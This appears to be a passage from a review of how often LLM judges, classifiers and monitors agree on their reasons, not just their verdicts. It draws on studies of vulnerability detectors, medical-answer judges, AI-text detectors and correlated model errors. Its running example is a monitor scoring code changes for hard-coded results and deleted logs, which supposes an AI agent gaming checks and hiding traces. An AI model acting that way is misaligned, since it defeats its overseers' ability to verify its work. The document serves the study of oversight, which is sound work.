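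McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, varying only the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, and pairs gave the same label on 93.1% of the examples on average. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have agreed on only about 72%, so the copies shared most of their errors. Yet on HANS examples that swap subject and object, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful copies used syntax, while the others treated a sentence roughly as an unordered collection of words. Even agreement on mistakes is therefore weak evidence that two models work in the same way.

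D'Amour and colleagues found similar divergence among image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 with different random seeds. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

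Pairs of copies disagreed on 50.9% of photographs in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, and on 24.5% of ordinary photographs from the same categories. They disagreed on only 16.0% of ordinary photographs overall, but comparing that figure with the ObjectNet result exaggerates the effect because ObjectNet covers fewer categories. The copies were right on only 25.9% of ObjectNet, and two models that are both wrong can disagree by choosing different wrong labels. The spread in accuracy on pixelated images is better evidence that the copies had learned different things.

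### Vulnerability detectors that name the wrong flaw

Current language models can give a reason for their answer, which makes some of these errors easier to see. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked ten LLMs whether pieces of real code contained a security flaw and what caused it. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labeled a function vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a call to `sprintf`. The real flaw was in a use of `strncpy`, which the model had described as good practice. A developer who followed the report would probably have repaired the wrong line.

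The main test used 114 known flaws, each with a vulnerable and a repaired version of the code. GPT-5 compared each cause the models gave with a reference, and it agreed with experts on about 95% of a sample of 400. Across two prompts, 725 of 2,394 correct verdicts, or 30.3%, came with the wrong cause. Telling the models which type of flaw to look for reduced the share from 34.6% to 26.1%.

These figures don't directly measure shortcut use, because many of the correct verdicts that missed the real cause may have been lucky guesses. The models were right in 2,394 of 4,560 attempts (52.5%) on a test where guessing would give 50%, and a model that guesses will seldom name the real cause. The newest models in the main test, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are both from 2025, so the rate may be quite different for the models of late 2026.

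In a second experiment, which tests for shortcuts more directly, Lu and colleagues changed surface features of 100 simple test programs, for example by renaming variables or adding code that never runs, while keeping the flaw. They scored the models with a version of F1 that credits a flag only if it names the right cause. The average score fell from about 53% to 27% with the basic prompt, and from 62% to 48% when the prompt named the type of flaw. The researchers attribute the drop to reliance on irrelevant features of the code. Some of it could also be because added code makes a program harder to follow.

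Some wrong reasons come from the design of the test. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a function with a length variable that overflows on inputs above 64 KB. A model that saw only this function labeled it vulnerable because a message might be shorter than 12 bytes, which can't happen in the full program. The label was right, but the model gave a wrong reason that it lacked the information to rule out. When the researchers supplied related code, the best of 13 models reached 67% accuracy. Lu and colleagues also supplied such context, so missing information is less likely to explain their results.

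Training can improve a model's explanations. Lu and colleagues trained a small model to write its analysis as a graph in which every step lists the earlier steps it depends on. The model scored 78.9% on their reasoning measure, compared with 76.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They credit both the graph and the specialized training data.

### When attribution methods disagree

An attribution map is a calculation about a model, and different calculations can give different answers for the same prediction. Suppose a monitor computes its suspicion score as

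score = 2 × (number of hard-coded results) + 0.1 × (number of deleted lines)

and a change has one hard-coded result and 50 deleted lines. The gradient method measures how much the score would change if a feature increased by one unit. It gives 2 for hard-coding and 0.1 for deletions, so hard-coding comes first. The gradient × input method multiplies each of these by the amount of the feature present. It gives 2 for hard-coding and 5 for deletions, so deletions come first. Both answers are correct, because the methods measure different things.

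Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six such methods. Four used gradients. The other two, LIME and KernelSHAP, altered the input repeatedly and recorded how the prediction changed. One of their measures compares the k most important features in two explanations:

feature agreement = (features in both top-k lists) / k

A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts a shared feature only if both methods rank it in the same position. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 features. On images, two gradient methods had a rank correlation of 0.001 across pixels, while LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored larger regions, reached 0.90.

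These measures should be compared with a chance level, as should measures of agreement between written reasons. Two random lists of k features, drawn from n, have an expected feature agreement of k/n and an expected rank agreement of 1/n. The 11 words were about a quarter of an average text, so chance would give a feature agreement of about 0.25 and a rank agreement of about 0.02. On a dataset about criminal defendants with only seven features, random lists of five would have an expected feature agreement of 0.71.

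Of 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had encountered disagreement between explanation methods in their work. One reply, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), proposes training models so that these methods agree more. That would make the explanations easier to use, but agreement between two methods doesn't prove that either correctly identifies what determined the model's output.

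Different maps for two classifiers are therefore evidence of different reasons only if the same method, with the same settings, produced both. Even then, the method can miss an important feature. Ross and colleagues trained a network on a dataset that combined measurements of flowers and tumours. LIME identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement, even though removing the flower measurements cut the network's accuracy from 92% to 81%. Editing the input, as in the causal tests of written explanations, can show whether a classifier relies on a feature that the method missed.

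### Training for different reasons

If people know which features are irrelevant, they can discourage a model from using them. Ross and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

loss = error on the labels + λ₁ × Σ(A × sensitivity)² + λ₂ × Σθ²

The first sum covers every input feature of every training example. A is 1 if someone has marked the feature as irrelevant in that example and 0 otherwise. Sensitivity is the gradient of the model's log probabilities with respect to the feature, and λ₁ sets the strength of the penalty. The last term is standard and keeps the model's weights θ small.

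Researchers trained a network on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and only 55% in the test. When the researchers penalized the network's sensitivity to the squares, measured by gradients, test accuracy rose to roughly the 96% it achieved on normal digits. However, a low penalty doesn't guarantee that the model ignores a feature, because the gradient can be close to zero even for a feature the model relies on.

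Often nobody knows in advance which features are shortcuts, so Ross and colleagues proposed training a series of models. They mark the features to which the first model was most sensitive, train a second with a penalty for relying on those features, and repeat until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. On the 5 × 5 images, the first model learned the corner rule, the second learned the top-middle rule, and the third did no better than guessing. On the digits with grey squares, the second model recovered normal accuracy although nobody had identified the squares as a problem. Later models sometimes went back to using the squares, so later models aren't necessarily better.

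The procedure produces alternatives but doesn't identify the right one. Ross and colleagues suggest that experts inspect the models, or review the examples on which they disagree. New data can reveal a problem even before anyone labels it. When there are two possible labels, exactly one of two classifiers is wrong each time they disagree, so

error rate of one + error rate of the other ≥ rate of disagreement

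The fault and deletion classifiers disagree on about 4% of the ordinary test data and 50% of the new data, where deletions are unrelated to faults. Because they disagree on half of the new data, their average accuracy there can't exceed 75%. Labelling a few of the disputed new items would show which classifier to trust, since the fault classifier is right on 98% of them. Labelling disputed items from the ordinary test data would not help, because each classifier is right on half of them. The method also depends on the classifiers having different weaknesses. If both count deleted lines, they will still agree on the new data, and half of their shared verdicts will be wrong.

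## LLM judges compared with human experts

Most classifiers return only a label, but an LLM judge can also explain its verdict, and researchers can compare that explanation with an expert's. In the studies so far, judges and experts often reach the same verdict for different reasons. This isn't always the judge's fault, since it may have worked from different instructions than the expert, and two experts may also disagree about the reason.

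### Missing information in medical answers

DeLucia and colleagues tested whether LLM judges could tell when a chatbot's answer to a patient left out information the patient needed to act safely or seek care in time. This is a demanding test because the judge has to know what the answer should include.

The researchers used three rubrics. General-Likert rated omissions on a three-point scale. Analytical-Rubric used a five-point scale, with each point tied to a level of potential harm. Dynamic-Checklist listed yes-or-no requirements specific to each question, and the score was the share the answer met. The first two rubrics also had versions with worked examples. The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM-70B, a Llama model with further biomedical training.

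The answers came from two datasets, MedExpert and HealthBench. For MedExpert, clinicians wrote 108 questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, and listed the omissions in five models' answers to each. DeLucia and colleagues counted an answer as incomplete if it had an omission worse than mild, which made 34% of the 540 answers incomplete. From HealthBench they took 1,281 questions, each with a prepared answer and a list of criteria from clinicians. GPT-4.1 checked the answers against the criteria, and the 77% that met fewer than three-quarters of their criteria counted as incomplete.

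Whenever the judge's verdict agreed with this reference, GPT-5 Mini acted as the matcher and compared the reasons.

| Shared verdict | Pairs of reasons | Same | Partly the same | Different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 8,725 | 24.6% | 45.2% | 30.2% |
| Complete | 6,211 | 49.4% | 1.3% | 49.3% |

The medical answer described earlier, about lifting weights during pregnancy, was one of the answers that both the clinician and the judge rated incomplete. The clinician scored its completeness at 50% and the judge at 60%. The clinician was concerned that weights could drop on the abdomen, but the judge's explanation didn't mention this risk. It listed other missing information, including conditions such as preeclampsia and advice on when to stop exercising and seek care, for example after painful contractions. If a developer used this explanation to revise the answer automatically, the new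 version would cover preeclampsia but still omit the risk of falling weights.

DeLucia and colleagues describe such a revision as fixing the wrong gaps. That description goes further than the evidence, because the clinician never called a warning about preeclampsia unnecessary. One real omission is enough to justify an "incomplete" verdict, so both reasons may be sound. The researchers treated the clinician's list as the standard and didn't ask clinicians to assess the additional omissions the judges listed.

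The near-even split for "complete" verdicts is harder to interpret because two of the matching rules can give opposite results for the same case. If the clinician found nothing missing and the judge mentioned one unimportant gap, one rule counts their reasons as the same because the judge considered the gap harmless, and another counts them as different because the clinician didn't mention it. Many of the 49.3% may therefore differ only over details that neither the judge nor the clinician thought serious.

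### How much of the agreement was luck

The judges were poor at identifying incomplete answers. Excluding one circular setting, their AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66 (guessing gives 0.5). To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review at least 90% of all answers. In an extreme case, GPT-5 Mini with the checklist caught practically every incomplete answer on MedExpert, but only 34% of the answers it flagged were incomplete, the same as the share in the whole dataset. It had flagged nearly everything, so it agreed with the clinicians on the incomplete answers without being able to distinguish them from complete ones.

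In the pooled data, the judges returned 12,165 "incomplete" verdicts, and the reference verdict was "incomplete" in 64.4% of all comparisons. If the judges had assigned those verdicts at random, about 7,840 would have matched the reference, which is about 90% of the 8,725 that actually did. Cohen's kappa for the pooled verdicts is only 0.13. The low match in reasons is therefore weak evidence about judges that are good at this task, and newer models may well be better at it.

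The 8,725 pairs are also not fully independent, because they come from applying 15 combinations of model and rubric to the same answers, only about 1,170 of which were incomplete. The recall figures for each judge imply that about 85% of the pairs come from HealthBench, where a model applied the clinicians' criteria to produce the reference verdict.

Some of those pairs seem to come from the circular setting, in which the judges received the clinicians' criteria as a checklist. DeLucia and colleagues write that they left this setting out of the comparison of reasons, but their counts add up to 27,135, and without it there could be at most 23,472 comparisons. If the counts include it, it supplies about 30% of the shared "incomplete" verdicts. A judge that has the clinicians' list should be more likely to name their points, so agreement on reasons may be lower than 24.6% in the other settings.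 For example, if half of the pairs in the circular setting matched fully, only about 14% of the others did.

The scoring also favoured the judges. The matcher measured only the share of the clinician's points that a judge also made, so extra complaints didn't lower a judge's score. GPT-5 Mini was both the matcher and one of the judges, and it had the shared verdict when it compared the reasons. Two of the researchers labelled ten examples to guide the matcher, but these don't measure its accuracy.

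### Reasons for preferring a reply

*PRIMEAPE* is a benchmark of 2,205 comparisons between two replies, in seven languages. For each comparison, an annotator chose a reply or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice. Twelve judge models did the same. A natural language inference model then estimated how strongly each sentence of the annotator's reason followed from the judge's reason. The average estimate, called coverage, ranged from 22.5% for Qwen2.5-7B to 39.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.

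Coverage was 36–39% when the judge's verdict matched the annotator's and 21–23% when it didn't. Part of that gap may be automatic, since a sentence such as "reply A is better" follows from any explanation that favours A. Asking about each criterion in a separate prompt made the judges write about twice as much but raised coverage only from 29.4% to 31.1%. The degree to which the annotators' reasons supported the judges' sentences fell from 22.5% to 12.7%.

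It's hard to know whether a coverage of 39% is low. Only one person annotated each comparison, so we don't know how much of that person's reason a second person would have covered. The researchers also didn't check the coverage scores against human judgments of whether two reasons match.

The results on wrong verdicts are firmer. In the automatic check described earlier, about 66% of the explanations for wrong verdicts implied the judge's own verdict. People then read 390 of the judges' explanations in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without seeing the replies, and tried to identify the preferred reply. When the judge was wrong, they recovered its verdict from 87% of the explanations and the correct verdict from only 2%. To catch these errors, a reviewer therefore has to compare the explanation with the replies, because the explanation usually agrees with the wrong verdict.

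### The same model with different instructions

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) found an even larger gap between agreement on verdicts and agreement on reasons, and traced most of it to the instructions. Twelve models solved school mathematics problems in eleven languages. An inspector, Claude Sonnet 5, read each solution alongside the correct answer, decided whether the solution was right, and looked for specific kinds of failure, mainly "compositional collapse", in which a model notices a required part of the problem but later drops or misuses it. Native speakers of all eleven languages then reviewed 179 of the solutions, deciding whether each answer was right and, if it was wrong, whether the solution showed compositional collapse.

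| Question | Raters | Solutions | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer right? | First reviewers and inspector | 178 | 0.932 |
| Did collapse occur? | First reviewers and inspector | 142 | 0.093 |
| Did collapse occur? | First and second reviewers | 121 | 0.659 |
| Did collapse occur? | Second reviewers and inspector | 106 | 0.147 |
| Did collapse occur? | Second reviewers and the inspector model with the reviewers' instructions | 106 | 0.636 |

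The high agreement on whether answers were right is unsurprising, since everyone had the correct answer. On collapse, the first reviewers and the inspector agreed on 50.7% of the wrong solutions, compared with 45.7% expected by chance.

People identified collapse fairly consistently, despite what those two results alone might suggest. To test whether the category was too vague, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language rate the same solutions independently, and the two groups of reviewers reached a kappa of 0.659. That figure leaves out 21 solutions that the second reviewers called unclear. Counting all of these as collapse would lower it to 0.467, still far above the inspector's agreement with either group.

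Beesetty then gave the same inspector model the reviewers' instructions, word for word, and had it label the same solutions. On the solutions where it gave a definite answer, its kappa with the second reviewers rose from 0.147 to 0.636. The model's labels under the two sets of instructions had a kappa of only 0.197 with each other.

The instructions differed in four ways. The inspector's definition of collapse included parts of the problem that the model had invented, while the reviewers' definition covered only parts it had noticed. The inspector had to look for evidence of every kind of failure in every solution, while the reviewers answered one yes-or-no question about solutions they had already judged wrong. Only the reviewers saw an example, and only the inspector was explicitly told to judge against the correct answer. Beesetty changed all four at once, so the experiment can't isolate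 the effect of each. The example may also have led the model and the reviewers to read the category in the same narrow way, which would raise agreement without making anyone more accurate.

The medical study may have a similar problem. MedExpert's clinicians looked for omissions that could cause harm, whereas judges using General-Likert had to check only whether the answer left out "any content it shouldn't". For the version with worked examples, DeLucia and colleagues also told the judges to look for missing information, warning signs and overlooked diagnoses. This changed the judges' reasons. Among the incomplete answers that judges wrongly passed, the share in which they hadn't noticed the clinician's concern fell from 77.0% to 49.9%, while the share in which they noticed it but treated it as minor rose by 27.3 percentage points. Among the complete answers that they wrongly flagged, complaints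 about missing specialist detail rose from 15.4% to 34.4%.

These errors come from items where the verdicts differed, but they show that a prompt can change what a judge checks for. They also suggest that better instructions have limits, since the judges identified more of the clinicians' concerns but did not agree with them on how serious those concerns were. Before attributing a difference in reasons to the model, researchers should give the model and the experts the same definition, question and examples.

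### Labels that depend on the order of the tests

Even when the instructions are fixed, the recorded reason can depend on an arbitrary choice. Beesetty's inspector could quote evidence for several kinds of failure in one solution, so a program gave each solution a single label by checking for the kinds in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. Of the 1,546 failures, 50.1% had evidence for more than one kind. Nearly all of these had evidence of both collapse and "reasoning drift", in which the early steps are correct but a later error spreads through the rest.

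Collapse was the most common label for all twelve models when the program tested for it first, but drift was the most common for eleven of them when the program tested for drift first. Across the six possible orders, collapse accounted for 26.4% to 76.4% of failures.

The same thing can happen when two overseers each record only one reason. Suppose Monitor A and Monitor B both notice the hard-coded total and the deleted log in the invoice change. If A's software prioritizes problems with results and B's prioritizes problems with files, A records the total and B records the log. Their reason agreement on that change is then 0, although they found the same two faults. Recording every reason avoids this.

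A faulty translation produced another apparent difference. In one problem, a man called Ibrahim has dogs with 13 spotted puppies each, and the answer is the share of all the puppies that have spots. The official answer, 801/900 or 89%, counts Ibrahim's 702 puppies as spotted. The Bengali and Chinese versions left out the words "with spots". If his puppies aren't counted as spotted, the answer is 99/900, or 11%, which is what the Bengali solutions gave. The models couldn't have dropped a detail that was missing from the problem, but the inspector reported collapse in 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese solutions. The two groups of reviewers reported it in 4 and 8.

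Over the whole sample, the inspector reported collapse 1.81 times as often as the first reviewers. Excluding this problem in every language lowers the ratio to 1.17 but raises kappa only to 0.180, so even when the inspector and the reviewers reported collapse about equally often, they disagreed about which solutions had it.

### How often people disagree about the reason

Two people with the same instructions and the same verdict may still explain it differently. The natural language inference figures from Hong and colleagues, cited earlier, give a rough idea of how often this happens. When all four annotators chose the same label, 24% of the pairs of explanations differed in type in one dataset and 38% in the other.

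The counts in *LiTEx* allow a similar estimate. Three people explained each of 1,002 labels. All three explanations had the same type on 389 items, two types appeared on 474, and three or more appeared on 139. With three explanations, a single type makes every pair match, two types make one pair in three match, and three types make none match. The share of matching pairs is therefore about

(389 + 474/3) / 1,002 = 55%

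and about 45% differ. This is approximate because the researchers split some explanations in two. The share also depends on the label. More than one type appeared on 78% of the items with the label "entailment" but only 48% of those with "neutral", a label that people usually justify by pointing out that the text doesn't mention something.

Some of this variation is personal habit. In one of Hong and colleagues' datasets, 54% of one annotator's explanations relied on general knowledge of how people and events usually behave, compared with 20% and 16% for two others who worked on largely the same items.

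People may also accept reasons that they didn't give themselves. *VariErr NLI* (2024), the source of Hong and colleagues' other dataset, collected 1,933 pairs of labels and explanations from four annotators, then had the same annotators judge whether each pair was valid. This second round was blinded and took place two months later, according to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026). In the medical study, clinicians could similarly assess the omissions that the judges named, without knowing who had named them. This would show how many of the 30.2% of different reasons were real omissions that the first clinician hadn't mentioned.

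Experts also disagree with one another. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu et al., 2023), two specialists in human rights law read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each of 76 alleged violations, they predicted the outcome and highlighted the facts that supported their prediction. Kappa for the highlighted words averaged 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56. It was low even when the specialists predicted the same outcome, at either 0.34 or 0.23. The correct figure is unclear because the paper contains two incompatible descriptions of how agreement between the predictions was coded.

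Incomplete instructions also contributed to the low agreement. The specialists said they needed to know whether an allegation was main or subsidiary. The average kappa was 0.09 for allegations missing from the court's database, which tends to omit subsidiary ones, and 0.28 for the rest.

Xu and colleagues also compared the specialists with classifiers trained to predict the outcomes. They used an attribution method to find the words that influenced each prediction, and kappa with the specialists was between 0.09 and 0.12. Adding the text of the relevant law to the input raised the classifiers' F1 from about 66% to 74% but left kappa almost unchanged, so the classifiers predicted better without their reasons becoming much more like the specialists'.

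In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026), a legal expert reviewed passages that two methods had extracted from ten cases to explain the predictions of a classifier with an F1 of 0.77. The expert judged whether the passages supported the finding of a violation and whether they were sufficient to establish it. One method's passages failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and the other's did in seven. Many passages were fragments such as "stated that, based", so the expert may have been rejecting the way the methods cut up the text more than the facts the classifier had used.

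Three LLMs made the same assessments, with little success. The highest kappa with the expert was 0.40, and its 95% confidence interval was wide (0.05 to 0.71) because there were only 30 sets of passages.

### How much of the mismatch human variation could explain

If a second expert would have differed from the first almost as much as the model did, most of the mismatch could be ordinary variation between people. One way to estimate this is to compare how far each pair falls short of perfect agreement:

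share explained = (1 − kappa between two people) / (1 − kappa between model and person)

| Comparison | Two people | Model and person | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in human rights cases | 0.24 | 0.09–0.12 | 84–86% |
| Collapse, inspector's instructions | 0.659 | 0.074–0.094 | 37–38% |
| Collapse, reviewers' instructions | 0.659 | 0.537–0.636 | 74–94% |

The high share in the legal study mostly reflects how little the specialists agreed. A model that highlighted words at random would have a kappa of 0, and human variation would still "explain" 76% of its mismatch. When experts agree this little, a single expert's reasons are a poor standard for judging a model. The mathematics results are more informative because the reviewers agreed fairly well. Human variation explained little more than a third of the inspector's mismatch under its original instructions, and most of the mismatch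 that remained after Beesetty replaced those instructions. The last row is approximate because it compares the model's results on 106 solutions with the reviewers' results on 121.

DeLucia and colleagues don't report how often two clinicians gave the same reason, so any estimate for the medical study has to rely on the language inference studies, where 24–45% of pairs differed. If only completely different reasons count as mismatches, the mismatch is 30.2%, and human variation could explain at least 79% of it, possibly all. If partial matches also count, the mismatch is 75.4%, and human variation could explain between 32% and 60% of it.

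The true share could lie outside both ranges. Two clinicians might differ more often than these annotators did, because two explanations are more likely to share one of eight broad types of reasoning than to name the same missing warning. But the clinicians' common training might make them differ less often. A second clinician's list of omissions for a few hundred of the same answers would give a much better estimate, if the judge and both clinicians worked from the same instructions.

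## LLM judges and monitors compared with each other

When researchers compare a model with an expert, they can treat the expert's reason as the standard. When they compare two models, neither reason is the standard, so a match shows only that both models identified the same thing. How much the match should raise confidence depends on why they both identified it.

### Detectors of AI-written text

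Desai and colleagues directly measured how much models agreed on their reasons, using the numbered observations described earlier. Each model judged separately whether a person or an AI had written a text's prose and which had come up with its ideas. On 36,427 documents from 24 datasets, Claude Opus 5.5 was right about the prose 95.0% of the time and about the ideas 88.7% of the time, averaged over the four combinations of human and AI prose and ideas. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 94.3% on prose and 90.2% on ideas. IdeaLens, a detector trained to recognize AI ideas, scored 87.1%. Opus 5.5 and Sol each mistook human prose for AI prose in about 0.1% of 9,687 English texts.

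The researchers then compared the explanations of Opus 5.5, Sol and Gemini 4 Argon in pairs on a sample of 2,854 documents. The table uses the scores defined earlier. Evidence F1 measures overlap in the points listed, interpretation measures how often the models' interpretations of a shared point match, and Decisive F1 measures overlap in the deciding factors.

| Pair | Verdict | Evidence F1 | Interpretation | Decisive F1 |
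|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas: Opus 5.5 and Sol | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Ideas: Opus 5.5 and Argon | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Ideas: Argon and Sol | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Prose: Opus 5.5 and Sol | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Prose: Opus 5.5 and Argon | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Prose: Argon and Sol | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

Desai and colleagues conclude that the models mostly rely on the same evidence and interpret it alike, but differ more over what settled the verdict. The claim about interpretation holds better for judgments of a text's prose than for judgments of its ideas. On ideas, Argon and Sol mostly listed the same points, but they differed on the direction or justification of 37% of the points they shared.

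The agreement on decisive factors may be weaker than it looks, because the scores are not corrected for chance. If two models list the same five points and each picks two at random as decisive, they will share 0.8 picks on average, which gives a Decisive F1 of 2 × 0.8 / 4 = 0.40. This is only a rough guide because the real lists vary in length, but the scores of 0.54 to 0.68 are not far above 0.40.

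Errors by the matcher probably don't explain the low scores. Two people checked how it identified the decisive factors, and their chance-corrected agreement with it (Gwet's AC1) was between 0.90 and 0.96. The matcher was Opus 5.5, one of the models being compared, but the pairs that include Opus don't consistently score higher. For example, Sol's points about ideas overlapped more with Argon's than with Opus's.

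The sample leaves out the hardest case, stories that people had rewritten in their own words from a model's ideas. In a separate test on 50 of these, Sol attributed the ideas to an AI in 72% of the stories and Argon in 30%, so the two disagreed on at least 42%. The table therefore describes reasons for verdicts that were mostly easy to agree on.

Dates affected Opus 5.5's verdicts less than its explanations implied. In 9.5% of its explanations of fully human texts, Opus argued that a date in the text showed it was written before LLMs existed. When Opus used this argument on texts with human ideas and AI prose, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. But when the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents, Opus changed at most four verdicts on either the ideas or the prose, no more than when it judged the same text twice. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 30 of its verdicts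 on ideas, compared with 11 when it judged the same text twice. So if both models cited a date, the date would be more likely to have affected DeepSeek's verdict than Opus's.

### Shared observations and different winners

*JudgeProfile* shows the opposite pattern, in which judges share reasons but reach different verdicts. Its judges compared 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources. They chose the better response and, in separate prompts, decided which one had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness. The researchers excluded two of the 21 judges because their attribute judgments depended heavily on the order of the responses. When comparing two judges, they counted an attribute only if neither judge's answer changed when the responses were swapped. The attribute agreement rates mentioned earlier come from the remaining 19 judges and were 91.9% when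 two judges chose the same winner and 85.9% when they chose different winners.

In one case, the 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two responses about home workouts, even though they agreed on the trade-off between them. All 19 found response B more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently found response A more insightful.

The researchers describe this with a formula that predicts each judge's choice from its attribute judgments:

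P(judge prefers A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d records which response has more of an attribute, each w is the weight the judge gives that attribute, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function. In a simplified workout example, A is more insightful (d = 1), B is more specific (d = −1), and b is 0. A judge that gives insight a weight of 2 and specificity a weight of 1 prefers A with probability σ(2 − 1) = 0.73. For a judge with the weights reversed, the probability is σ(1 − 2) = 0.27.

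Each judge's fitted weights were stable across two halves of its data (reliability of 0.91 to 0.99), but weights from different judges had an average correlation of 0.61. For example, Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The weights summarize which attributes are associated with a judge's choices and do not establish that those attributes caused the choices.

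A stricter comparison used pairs of verdicts where two judges had at least 20 attribute judgments in common and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases. A natural explanation is that they weighted the attributes differently, but the comparison ignores any attribute on which either judge was inconsistent, and some of those may have affected the verdicts.

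However, agreement was well below average on some of the most important attributes. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on harmfulness 91.5% of the time, but on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time and on the correctness of the final answer 66.0%. If chance agreement is 50%, kappa is 0.28 for factual accuracy and 0.72 for the average attribute. Judges that choose different winners on a factual question may therefore disagree about the facts as well as about how much they matter.

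These figures also come from answers to the researchers' questions. A judge explaining its own verdict would mention only a few of the 87 attributes, and two judges might choose different ones. The 85.9% is best read as agreement on the reasons available to the judges, which could be much higher than agreement on the reasons they would state.

The researchers kept every attribute judgment fixed and fitted new weights to reference labels, which came from people, AI models or benchmarks. Average accuracy on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Some of that gain came from a benchmark where differences in style made the labels easy to predict, and without that benchmark the gain was 4.0 percentage points. The judges' attribute judgments therefore contained useful information that their verdicts didn't fully reflect.

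### Writing the reason before the verdict

Asking for a reason can also change how often judges agree on the verdict. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, six inexpensive Claude, GPT and Gemini models judged whether counsellors in short constructed dialogues had followed rules, such as asking about the client's situation before giving advice. The models gave either a verdict alone or a rationale followed by a verdict. When they gave a rationale first, kappa between providers rose from 0.55 to 0.64 in Korean and from 0.71 to 0.78 in English, closing 20% and 24% of the gap to perfect agreement.

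The study used no human labels, so higher agreement could mean that the judges had become more accurate or made more of the same mistakes. Results from other tasks support both explanations. In Desai and colleagues' experiment, structured reasoning improved accuracy on the origin of ideas but made almost no difference for prose (88.8% without it and 88.5% with it). Tapwal and colleagues found that assessing criteria first made judges more likely to favour a padded summary. If two judges both make this mistake, their agreement will rise as their accuracy falls.

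A correct rationale didn't always lead to the correct verdict. The researchers wrote each rule in an affirmative and a negated form with the same meaning. One negated Korean rule said that the counsellor does not finish the final turn without summarizing. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarized, then marked the rule as violated. It gave the right verdict on the affirmative form. For this rule, the verdict changed between the two Korean forms but not between the two English forms in 25 combinations of model and dialogue. In 23 of them, the verdict on the negated Korean form contradicted the verdicts on the other three forms.

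Two judges can give the same accurate reason and weigh everything identically, yet reach opposite verdicts because one has misapplied the rule. *JudgeProfile*'s weights would not explain the disagreement, and a reader who checked only the reasons would miss the error.

### Shared reasons as evidence of truth or of common training

Two models may cite the same point because it is true, or because similar training has taught them to look for it. In the study of AI-written text, the correct labels were known, which helps tell these explanations apart. The models were usually right, and many of their cues matched earlier research on AI writing. For example, they treated hedged assertions as a sign of AI prose and precise technical detail as a sign of human ideas. They might have learned these cues from that research, but false cues would not have helped them classify texts accurately, however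 widely repeated the cues were.

Accurate models can make the same mistakes. Among texts in which an AI had written or edited the prose for a person's ideas, Opus 5.5 recognized the AI prose in 82.4% and Sol in 83.3%. If their errors were independent, they would have agreed on 72% of these texts, but they agreed on 93% in the explanation sample. If their accuracy in that sample was the same as in the full collection, both missed the AI prose in about 14% of the texts, compared with the 3% expected from independent errors.

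Those shared misses could come from hard items or doubtful labels as well as from common training. The datasets label a text as AI prose if it has passed through a model at all, and the lightest edits in one dataset changed a median of only 2% of the words. Almost any detector would miss such edits, and one could argue that "human" is the better label for those texts.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using two leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models picked wrong answers at random on four-option questions, they would match 33% of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even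 when their providers and architectures differed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy, since two accurate models must agree often. For models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with k options, the agreement expected from independent errors is

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

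The measure puts the agreement expected by chance, given each model's accuracy, into the kappa formula. It compares the probabilities that the models assign to each option, not only their final answers. In a simplified example using final answers, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 65.3% by chance. If they agree on 80%, their adjusted similarity is (0.800 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.42. Goel and colleagues found that LLM judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

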